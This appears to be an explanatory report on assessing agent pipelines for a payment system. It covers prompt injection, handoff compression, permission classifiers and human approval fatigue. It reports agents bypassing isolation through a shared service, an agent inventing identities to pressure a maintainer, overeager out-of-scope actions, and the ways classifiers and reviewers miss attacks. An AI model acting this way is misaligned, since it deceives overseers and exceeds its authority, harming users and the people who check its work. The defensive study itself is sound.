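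Schwarz and colleagues identify a more serious obstacle for AI systems in the procedure's assumptions. These are that certified parts are basically secure, that new weaknesses arise only at the declared interfaces, and that very little extra code joins the parts. But an agent and an approval interface usually depend on prompts, queues and stored files that belong to neither product. The declared interface is also less informative than usual, because a "comments" field can carry any instruction written in English.

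The smartcard industry uses another procedure, composite evaluation, which the Common Criteria now include as a separate package. The evaluator starts with a certified platform and assesses the complete product built on it, however much connecting code it contains. This seems a better model for the payment system. The register, the fixed rule and the release software would form the platform, and the evaluator would examine the agent, the assistant and everything that joins them.

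### Security properties that a connection removes

Even a property proved for each component may not hold once the components are connected. The best-known example is noninterference, which for secrecy means that changing the secret inputs can't change what public users see. In 1987 the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that a system can lack noninterference although each of its components has it (recounted in Alvim, 2011, *Formal Approaches to Information Hiding*).

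A small example with two devices shows how this can happen. Each device receives and sends secret messages, choosing at random whether to send an odd or even number. At the end of the day, it publicly reports whether the total number of messages it received and sent is odd or even. By itself, this report reveals nothing about the messages received, because the random choice makes an odd or even total equally likely whatever the device received.

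Now connect the devices so that each sends its messages to the other, while device A also receives $e$ messages from outside. If A sends $a$ messages and B sends $b$, then A's total is $e + a + b$ and B's total is $a + b$. The difference is

$$(e + a + b) - (a + b) = e.$$

If one device announces "odd" and the other "even", everyone knows that an odd number of secret messages arrived from outside, even though neither device has malfunctioned. Device A's random choice used to hide the secret, but the public can now use B's announcement to cancel out that choice.

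The same arithmetic applies to untrusted information. Suppose the payment software acts when two components give different signals. A letter from an outsider could control the payment even if neither signal alone showed any connection with the letter, so testing the components one at a time would miss the letter's influence.

McCullough proposed a stricter property called restrictiveness. Alvim describes it as requiring that no secret information affect the behaviour a public user sees. The two devices fail it because each one calculates its announcement from secret messages and then disguises the result.

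Cryptographers have found a similar problem with some protocols that let several parties compute a result without revealing their private inputs. Mathematicians have proved these protocols secure when they run alone, but Xu (2014), in *Emergent Behavior in Cybersecurity*, notes that some of them are insecure when larger systems run them at the same time, because an attacker may then be able to order the messages to their advantage. Xu also points out that nobody can verify noninterference from a single run. One night's log, however detailed, doesn't show what the payment agent would have done if a letter had been different.

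#### A proof that covers the whole program

One way around McCullough's result is to prove the property for the connected system directly. The agent language LLMbda tracks labels at every step of a program. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of noninterference for every program written in LLMbda, including agents that write and run new code. If the company wrote the agent, the interface and the handoff as one LLMbda program, the theorem would apply to the whole program.

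The theorem is probabilistic, because a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. Roughly, changing the untrusted inputs doesn't change how likely each trusted result is. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program finishes, so an untrusted input might still make a program stop.

That exception can become serious when someone adds another part. Garby and colleagues give an example from CaMeL, whose interpreter blocks any run that would break the security policy. Whether it blocks a run can reveal one bit of a secret. Most security methods tolerate a leak of that size. But an ordinary retry loop surrounds the interpreter, and CaMeL doesn't track information through the loop. An attacker who can cause repeated runs could learn the whole secret one bit at a time, and 27 runs would be enough for an eight-digit account number.

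LLMbda's guarantee holds only inside the language, and only if incoming data is labeled correctly. For cases such as a change of bank, LLMbda provides an explicit endorsement command. Using it weakens the guarantee about trust but not the one about secrecy. The proof can't show whether the employee who confirmed the account did so properly.

Garby and colleagues have already used the method to build an agent in LLMbda, which they tested on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. The LLMbda agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The computer-checked proofs cover both the language as defined on paper and the interpreter that calls the model.

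### Connections that nobody listed

Each of these methods needs a complete list of connections, and real systems tend to have more connections than their diagrams show. Security researchers have long known that almost anything two programs share can carry a message. In one of Alvim's examples, a user with high clearance sends bits to a user with low clearance through file permissions, which nobody designed for communication. The high-clearance user allows or refuses access to a file, and the low-clearance user tries to write to it and reads success as 1 and failure as 0.

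Capable AI agents can find such connections on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident during internal cybersecurity tests, in which agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared internal service.

In the payment system, any of the shared items listed earlier, such as a search tool or a memory store, could let information bypass the official handoff and its labels and checks. Before a company claims freedom from interference between the two parts, it has to find these connections.

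An extra connection can also change whether a problem dies out. Xu gives a simple model of an infection in a network where any of $n$ computers can attack any other. Defenders clean an infected computer with probability $\beta$ in each step, and an infected computer infects another with probability $\gamma$. The infection eventually disappears if

$$n - 1 < \frac{\beta}{\gamma}.$$

With $\beta = 0.30$ and $\gamma = 0.02$, the limit is 15. Two separate networks of 10 computers each are below it, since $n - 1$ is 9. If the networks are connected, $n - 1$ becomes 19 and the infection persists, although the defences are as good as before. A planted instruction that spreads between agents through a shared memory might behave similarly, but the model is too simple to predict real rates.

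### A checklist for the assessor

An assessor can look for these hazards before running any large test:

1. Write down the outcomes that the connected system must never produce, such as an outsider choosing where a payment goes. The developers' own lists may leave out outcomes that their part couldn't cause alone.
2. List what each part can do, including everything its tools and passwords allow. Ask people who know the payment process, and someone who thinks like a thief, which abilities would be dangerous together. Then compute the closure.
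3. If the closure contains a forbidden outcome, remove one of the abilities it needs or add a requirement that neither part can meet.
4. Follow each path from outside text to a payment. Find at least one check on it that is strong enough for the whole span, and don't count two weaker checks as a substitute without evidence that they fail independently.
5. Compare every place the agent can write with every place the interface can read. Include logs, queues, error messages, file names and access rights. A harmless marker that the assessor plants in each place the agent can write will help to show where the agent's output ends up.
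6. Look for anything that repeats, such as automatic retries. A leak or a miss that seems tolerable once may not be tolerable after a thousand attempts.
7. For each connection, either examine it or record the condition that makes it safe and name the person who maintains that condition. "Only employees write drafts" is a condition of this kind, and connecting the agent breaks it.
8. Run the same case several times with only the outsider's text changed, and compare what the payment software does. Repeat each version, since a model's answers vary anyway.
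9. Go through the list again whenever someone adds a tool, a shared folder or another agent.

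## Checking what is lost or altered at the handoff

A handoff can cause harm even when it works as designed and is the only connection between the two parts. By morning the payment agent has read dozens of letters, and the clerk sees only a few lines about each. If the agent noticed that nobody had confirmed a new account, that helps only if those lines include the fact in a form that makes the clerk stop.

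### An account of the work

Developers have agents pass on summaries because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. In Claude Code, the main agent (the orchestrator) can start a second agent, called a subagent, and give it part of a task. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends this when a side task would fill the main conversation with logs and file contents, since the subagent works separately and "returns only the summary". The orchestrator then judges the subagent's account of the work, as the clerk judges the payment agent's account.

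Agents also summarise for themselves. When a long session nears the limit on how much text the model can process, the software replaces the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but it can't recover an omitted rule that someone stated only in the conversation.

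An assessor should therefore save and compare three things for each task:

- The source record: the documents, the company's rules and any problem that the agent found.
- The transmitted record: the exact text and fields that crossed the handoff.
- The action taken: what changed afterwards in the supplier file or at the bank.

The assessor should record the action's effects, because a command can do more than its name suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that Claude Code's classifier allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One deployed a project but also overwrote its source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. A short report of what each command changed was enough to expose the problem. For the payment system, the assessor can do the same by comparing the supplier file before and after each approval.

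### When a requirement becomes a remark

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a problem that one agent correctly found still stops the next agent. Each task was an invented office request with a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids some action until someone resolves it. For example, an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security review has not approved it.

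The experiment covered 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with the full record first identified the blocker. A model then wrote a handoff under one of several conditions, such as an existing plan or repeated assurances of low risk. Finally, an executor that saw the handoff and the goal, but not the full policy record, chose an action. Because the reviewer always found the blocker and the permissions stayed the same, the experiment isolates what happens after a correct finding.

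Sun and colleagues count a blocker as deactivated if the handoff weakens or loses it so that the action no longer clearly depends on resolving it. The handoff may still mention the problem. In their illustration, the handoff describes a missing approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the deadline. The executor acknowledges that approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

| Handoff condition | Episodes | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
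|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly (controls) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Responsibility deferred to the next agent | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Past approval used as a precedent | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Repeated compression | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Blocker absorbed into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Compression that keeps a fixed structure | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

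Repeated compression damaged almost every handoff but led to about half as many forbidden actions as deferring responsibility did. This may be because a deferred check looks like permission to decide, which a compressed record does not, even though it is incomplete.

These rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary handoffs fail. The conditions were designed to put pressure on the blocker, and a single model response simulated all the stages of repeated compression. The executor was also told to treat the handoff as authoritative and mere caveats as non-blocking. Models differed greatly too. Across all conditions, one configuration took no forbidden actions, while another took them in 58.3% of episodes. The damage to the blocker still seems real, however. Five other models judged 240 handoffs without being shown the conditions, and a majority of them found the blocker inactive in 90% of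 the altered or partly repaired handoffs and under 2% of the intact ones.

Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, by adding four fields: a stop label, the missing prerequisite, who can resolve it and a permitted fallback. Each handoff went to two executors, for 128 runs per version. Without the repair, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four fields, they recognised it in 99.2% and never chose a forbidden action. The repair also replaced the recommended action, so the restored information may not account for all of the improvement.

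In a related test with freshly written handoffs, the forbidden-action rate was 81.2% without repair. Adding only the missing prerequisite lowered it to 73.4%, while adding only the stop label lowered it to zero. So telling the executor that an approval was missing had little effect unless the handoff also made clear that this was a reason to stop.

### Why a safe result can hide the damage

The executors could also behave safely when the handoffs were not repaired. When Sun and colleagues left the same 64 handoffs unchanged but told the executors to check for visible authorization, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. Similarly, light summarising deactivated a quarter of the blockers but led to no forbidden actions.

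An assessor who counted only harmful actions would have passed both systems. But an executor's caution protects only its own step, and other people and programs may use the same record later.

Suppose an assessor sends the payment system 100 letters asking for changes that nobody has confirmed. In 30 drafts the agent describes the confirmation call as a formality, and the fixed rule holds all 100 payments. The wrong-payment rate is zero, but 30% of the handoffs are damaged. A clerk who believes the call is a formality might ask a colleague to enter the new account in the register, and the fixed rule would then let the payment through. The assessor should report both rates, since the rate of damaged handoffs can show a weakness before any money is lost.

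### How Claude Code checks delegated work

According to Anthropic, the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user receives only the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups) and the project's instruction file. The software removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, where planted instructions would usually appear. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. However, these omissions also prevent the classifier from determining whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up.

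A fast filter first answers yes or no, and a slower stage reasons about only the actions that the filter flags. Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show what the slower stage changes:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

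The reasoning stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

Delegation makes this mistake more likely because, inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message. A task the user never requested then looks fully authorised. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, offers some indirect support. It tested the classifier by instructing an agent to make particular tool calls, and the classifier allowed every call when the instruction was in the user's input.

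Anthropic therefore has the classifier check a task before the subagent starts, while the task is still recognisable as the orchestrator's choice. The classifier can refuse the task at this point. The usual checks then apply to each of the subagent's actions. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and final report, because planted text could have taken over the subagent midway. If the classifier finds a problem, the orchestrator still receives the report, with a security warning at the top.

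Treating the two ends differently is reasonable for coding. Refusing a task prevents its actions, but a report comes back after the actions have happened, and discarding it could leave the orchestrator unaware of them. For payments, a warning seems too weak, because the executors in the handoff experiment set aside remarks of that kind. Holding the draft would only cause a delay.

#### Later tests

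Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (July 2026) lists questions for developers raised by Apollo's attacks on the classifier, including what counts as user authorisation and how much a checker should see. In August, Anthropic reported that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements to the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

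Another evaluator, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. We can learn little about the classifier from this result, because only 0.09% of injections succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no additional safeguards.

The classifier caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did, but it did much worse in an independent test on deliberately vague requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions, or 54% (95% interval roughly 35% to 72%). The checkers in two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, approved 93% and 80% of their own agents' out-of-scope actions.

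Missing information explains most of these errors. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs, such as a rule that the user could delete only their own files. When Yang and colleagues added one statement of the permitted scope and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8% and its false-block rate from 42% to 2%. (The starting miss rate was 67%, not 54%, because the classifier doesn't always judge the same action the same way.) In 384 complete reruns with the statement, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

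The scope statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete than a company's rules usually are. Even so, a checker can hardly enforce a limit it never receives. In Claude Code, a limit stated in conversation can also disappear during compaction, and Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule when the user needs a hard guarantee.

### Remedies, and how they did in tests

#### Structured fields

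The handoff can have separate fields for conditions and permissions, and any summary must keep those fields. In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, compression that kept such a structure still deactivated 27.8% of blockers but led to no forbidden actions. They also ran small tests in two common agent frameworks, with eight episodes for each test condition. Repeated compression led to forbidden actions in six of the eight episodes in one framework and seven of the eight in the other, while compression that kept the structure led to none in either.

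Fields are easy to add to a handoff, and software can reject a handoff that leaves one empty. But a model that fills them in can write "confirmed" by mistake, and the fields won't include a problem that the agent never noticed.

#### The original problem

To catch a mistake that the first agent didn't notice, the next stage needs something to check the work against. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, split maths problems across four stages and put a wrong intermediate result into the first. When each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, three of the four models tested kept 23–37% of their fault-free accuracy, while the fault made no detectable difference to the fourth. Those three kept 69–71% when every later stage could also see the original problem.

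An added inspector agent helped only if it could see the problem. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher with an informed inspector than with a blind one, and on two models the blind inspector changed no answers. On pipelines without a fault, it made two models less accurate. Passing along the full message history didn't help either, because the history contained the fault.

A clerk who has only the agent's summary is in much the same position as the blind inspector. Seeing the supplier's letter would help the clerk catch a misread account number, but the clerk would still need the register to catch a forged letter.

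#### Fixed contract checks

A contract check is ordinary software that compares each handoff with written rules before the next stage can use it. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) tested such checks in 522 trials of six simulated workflows, including invoicing and insurance claims. In one trial, the software stopped a payout of €1,310 when the contract allowed only €810.

The first version of the paper reported better results in all six workflows. An audit then found that some of the scoring had counted false alarms as successes, and Elina withdrew the claim. Of the 94 times the software halted work, 45 stopped the planted error, 13 stopped another real error and one was a proper request for help. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms. Eight of these happened because the software treated a valid empty answer, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing information. If false alarms count as failed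 work, the checks made results worse in four of the six workflows.

Fixed checks give the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong. They also cover only what someone can write as a rule. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules in instruction files for Claude Code. An automated estimate found that built-in controls can enforce 16.6% of these rules, and the paper finds even that too high compared with human labels. Enforcing "Never commit secrets", for example, requires inspecting a file's contents, which permission patterns don't do.

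#### An authorization gate

An authorization gate runs immediately before an action and blocks it unless a written policy allows it, whatever any model has concluded. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built one into a system where a researcher agent gathers information, a validator reviews the task and an executor changes a database. They used 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe.

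In the harsher of two attacks, Safin and colleagues replaced the validator with a program that approved everything and could forge the validator's digital signature. The attack bypassed the validator every time, but the gate still blocked all the unsafe actions, which all went through without it. Because the gate checked both the signature and the policy, they also tested each check alone. The policy check stopped all the unsafe actions, while the signature check stopped none because the attacker had the key.

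The other attack put a forged approval in a document that the researcher retrieved. It caused no unsafe actions, even without the gate, but it led the validator to block about half of the legitimate tasks. Adding a model that removed false claims of approval reduced the share blocked to 7%. The gate can only refuse actions, so it couldn't have unblocked these tasks.

This was a small test with one model, and the same team wrote the tasks and the policy. A result of zero shows that the gate enforced its policy, but not that the policy was right. Still, the gate was the only remedy here that kept working after the preceding review had failed completely.

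### The payment handoff with structured fields

The payment company already has a gate, because the fixed rule releases a payment only if the account matches the register. It still needs a handoff that tells the clerk why a payment is on hold. Suppose a letter announces a new account that isn't in the register. The draft could then contain:

| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Stop: account not confirmed | Software that searches the register |
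| Missing condition | Call the number in the signed contract | Company policy |
| Who can resolve it | An authorised employee in accounts | Company policy |
| Until then | Hold the payment and leave the supplier file unchanged | Company policy |
| Agent's remarks | The supplier's stated reason for the change | The agent, marked as untrusted |

Ordinary software fills in the first four fields after the agent finishes, so the agent can't turn the call into a formality. The interface shows these fields to the clerk without passing them through the assistant. The approve button stays inactive until the register contains the account. The fixed rule ignores all five fields, so a damaged draft can't release a payment by itself.

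To test this, the assessor can plant letters that give unconfirmed bank accounts. Some should say that the accounts team has already agreed to the change, and some should arrive on nights busy enough to trigger compaction. For each letter, the assessor compares the source record, the draft and the resulting change, and counts damaged handoffs separately from wrong changes. If none of 300 handoffs is damaged, the assessor can be 95% confident that the true damage rate for letters like these is below 1%. The test should also include genuine, confirmed changes of bank, because a system that holds every payment would otherwise pass.

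## Measuring how much the human supervisor catches

Even a complete and accurate handoff helps only if the clerk reads it. The payment company can fall back on its fixed rule, but many tasks have no such rule, and then the person who approves the action may be the only checker. An assessor should treat that person like any other component, with a miss rate that must be measured under working conditions.

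### One dangerous command among many prompts

In the largest measurement, a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary permission requests. They worked in an environment set up for the study, where nothing dangerous ran even if they approved it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

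Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. These figures are enough to work out a joint table, which Anthropic doesn't print:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

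The middle column matters most for a system with two checkers. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2%. Anthropic published the counts but not this percentage, which is less than half the testers' overall rate. The 95% interval is about 2% to 11%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the interval should be wider if the 116 misses came from just a few kinds of command.

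Adding a tester behind the classifier would therefore have lowered the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to only 10.4%. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

There are several reasons not to apply these rates directly to other systems. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results when it made auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the results give a rate for the group but don't show whether some people are reliable checkers. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped the classifier. Yang and colleagues found that the classifier missed about half of the out-of-scope actions in vaguer tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, another independent test on ambiguous cases, also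 found a miss rate well above Anthropic's published figure.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users may choose manual approval for different kinds of work.

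The software developer Simon Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but accepts that constant approval requests don't make people safer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### How much the rate varies

Other researchers have planted harmful proposals or errors in different settings. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had people do tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of a compromised agent, then asked them whether anything had seemed unusual. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave programmers a coding agent that sometimes introduced a bug that the supplied tests didn't detect.

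In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to approve or reject 12 proposals each, half of them unsafe.

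| Study | Supervisors | Share of harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 303 people doing a task of their own | 8.6% with a one-time notice, 25.0% with an interrupting alert |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 27.8%, then 51.4% after they saw their first results |
| Yan | 34 people who decided on every action | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 volunteers | 45.0% to 75.8%, depending on the display |

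These studies differ in too many ways to rank, but the highest catch rates come from people whose only task was judging proposals and who often saw harmful ones. An accounts clerk's work may resemble theirs more in its focus on judging proposals than in how often harmful ones appear.

### Fatigue and rarity

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, but these figures compare different testers, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

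*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by following the same 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code in open-source projects. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, and the study had no direct measure of code quality. The drop in comments makes fatigue more plausible but doesn't establish it.

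In production, Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out a piece of work for approval. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans. Neither rate measures how often users miss harmful requests, because nobody knows how many of the requests were harmful, and a user may reject a harmless plan out of preference.

Tired users may also switch the check off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code with permission checks bypassed or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 42.1% sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue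 or information overload.

Cutting the number of prompts doesn't automatically help, though. In one of Yan's conditions, a model screened the actions first and sent people 10 of the 18, including all 7 that overreached. People approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 40.3% among people who decided on every action. In another, participants wrote standing rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that came back to them as prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over a working day.

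People also tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images. The miss rate fell as such images became more common, a pattern that other researchers have found in baggage screening and radiology. At 10%, a majority vote of seven students did even worse, because the students tended to make the same mistake.

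In the payment example, 1 in 100 drafts is harmful. If the company improves the agent until only 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the clerk will probably miss a larger share of those that remain. The clerk's rating therefore depends partly on how good the agent is, even if the interface stays the same. A test in which half the drafts are harmful will also overstate the share the clerk catches in ordinary work.

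### Time, expertise and confidence

Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden bug and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the bug, so this doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives more direct evidence about effort from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. The report treats this as part of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

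Expertise helped in the programming study. Beginners resolved 16.7% of the hidden bugs, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only 6 beginners and 7 advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In the study of compromised agents, technical professionals did slightly worse than other participants, but not by enough to show a real disadvantage. These results are compatible if subject knowledge helps people find mistakes when they are already checking for them but doesn't make them more likely to check.

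Professionals can also miss errors in their own field. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, 4 of which contained errors. The physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to the medical information service Epocrates.

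However, a professional clerk may do much better than Anthropic's testers, though the company still has to measure how much better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the three that found bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used paid online workers with no stake in the answer.

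A visible failure makes people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden bugs when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they resolved 1 of 11.

Asking supervisors how well they are doing is close to useless. Programmers who had missed a bug rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of displaying an agent's steps raised users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. Yan's participants felt similarly in control under all three designs, although the one with standing rules blocked the least overreach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a review process can be overloaded without anyone noticing, long before it lets a specific failure through.

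### Information that did not come from the agent

A clerk who has nothing to compare a draft with can't catch its errors by paying closer attention. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that reconciles supplier invoices. The user says the auditor may receive only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and only the file's history shows the problem.

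The volunteers judged proposals like this one with four different displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
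| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the last two displays, the history came from separate software that recorded the agent's actions and did not use the agent's own account of them. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging that information around the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

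Even with either of the fuller displays, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals when the violation depended on several earlier steps. In a separate test, the recording software missed about 11% of violations, and a reviewer who relied on its statement of the consequence would miss them too.

Some reviews work well. *For the record*, an overview of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It probably helps if the reviewer can check the note against a recording or their own memory of the appointment. Omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

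People have also stopped agents that were trying to deceive them. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed after a cybersecurity test. An agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, and a human reviewer caught it. Neely concludes that people approving an agent's actions need context from a source other than the agent.

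### Designing the approval step

The company should first reduce how many harmful drafts reach the clerk. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-using agents, in which the choice of method affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. Fixed rules can decide whatever doesn't need judgement, so the clerk has less to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and contrasts a system that refers 5 actions a day with one that refers 500. Its results come from modelling, not from tests on people.

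The remaining decisions should be large enough to be worth reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the changes together. This fits the high rejection rate for plans. But a single approval then covers many changes, so for bank details, one supplier's change is probably a large enough unit.

For each change, the screen should state the consequence, such as "the next payment will go to an account that nobody has confirmed", and show the register entry beside the proposed account. Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the work and are easy to verify. The interrupting alert did best in their study, but its advantage over a constant reminder (25.0% against 20.0%) is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. Rejecting a draft should take no more work than approving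 it.

Stopping a task early can be a useful habit. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising agents that operate websites avoided more of the manipulative designs, largely by ending tasks when the agent did something unexpected. They also missed some actions while switching between the agent's plan and the live screen. A "hold and ask" button would make it easier for the payment clerk to choose caution.

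### Planting errors in the clerk's queue

The company can measure the miss rate by inserting known errors into ordinary work. The errors should come from the agent's real failures, because the original 5% figure was weak in relying on how well the clerk caught invented ones.

1. Collect harmful drafts that the agent has produced, including some that the clerk approved and that came to light later, for example through a supplier's complaint. Anthropic took its 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. A set made only from refusals would contain just the errors that people already catch.
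2. Keep everything that would have appeared on the clerk's screen, including the agent's summary and the assistant's explanation. Rewriting them could remove whatever made the error convincing.
3. Mix the drafts into the normal queue at a low rate and at random positions, including late on busy mornings. Have the release software block them even if the clerk approves.
4. Tell the clerks that test drafts exist, but not when to expect them.
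5. Record each decision, how long it took, its position in the queue and whether the clerk opened the register. Count the genuine drafts that the clerk rejects too.

To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, the company would need 59 test drafts without a miss. If one draft in 100 is a test, that takes about 5,900 drafts. A clerk who misses only 1% would pass this test just 55% of the time, so the company should plan for a larger sample and allow a few misses.

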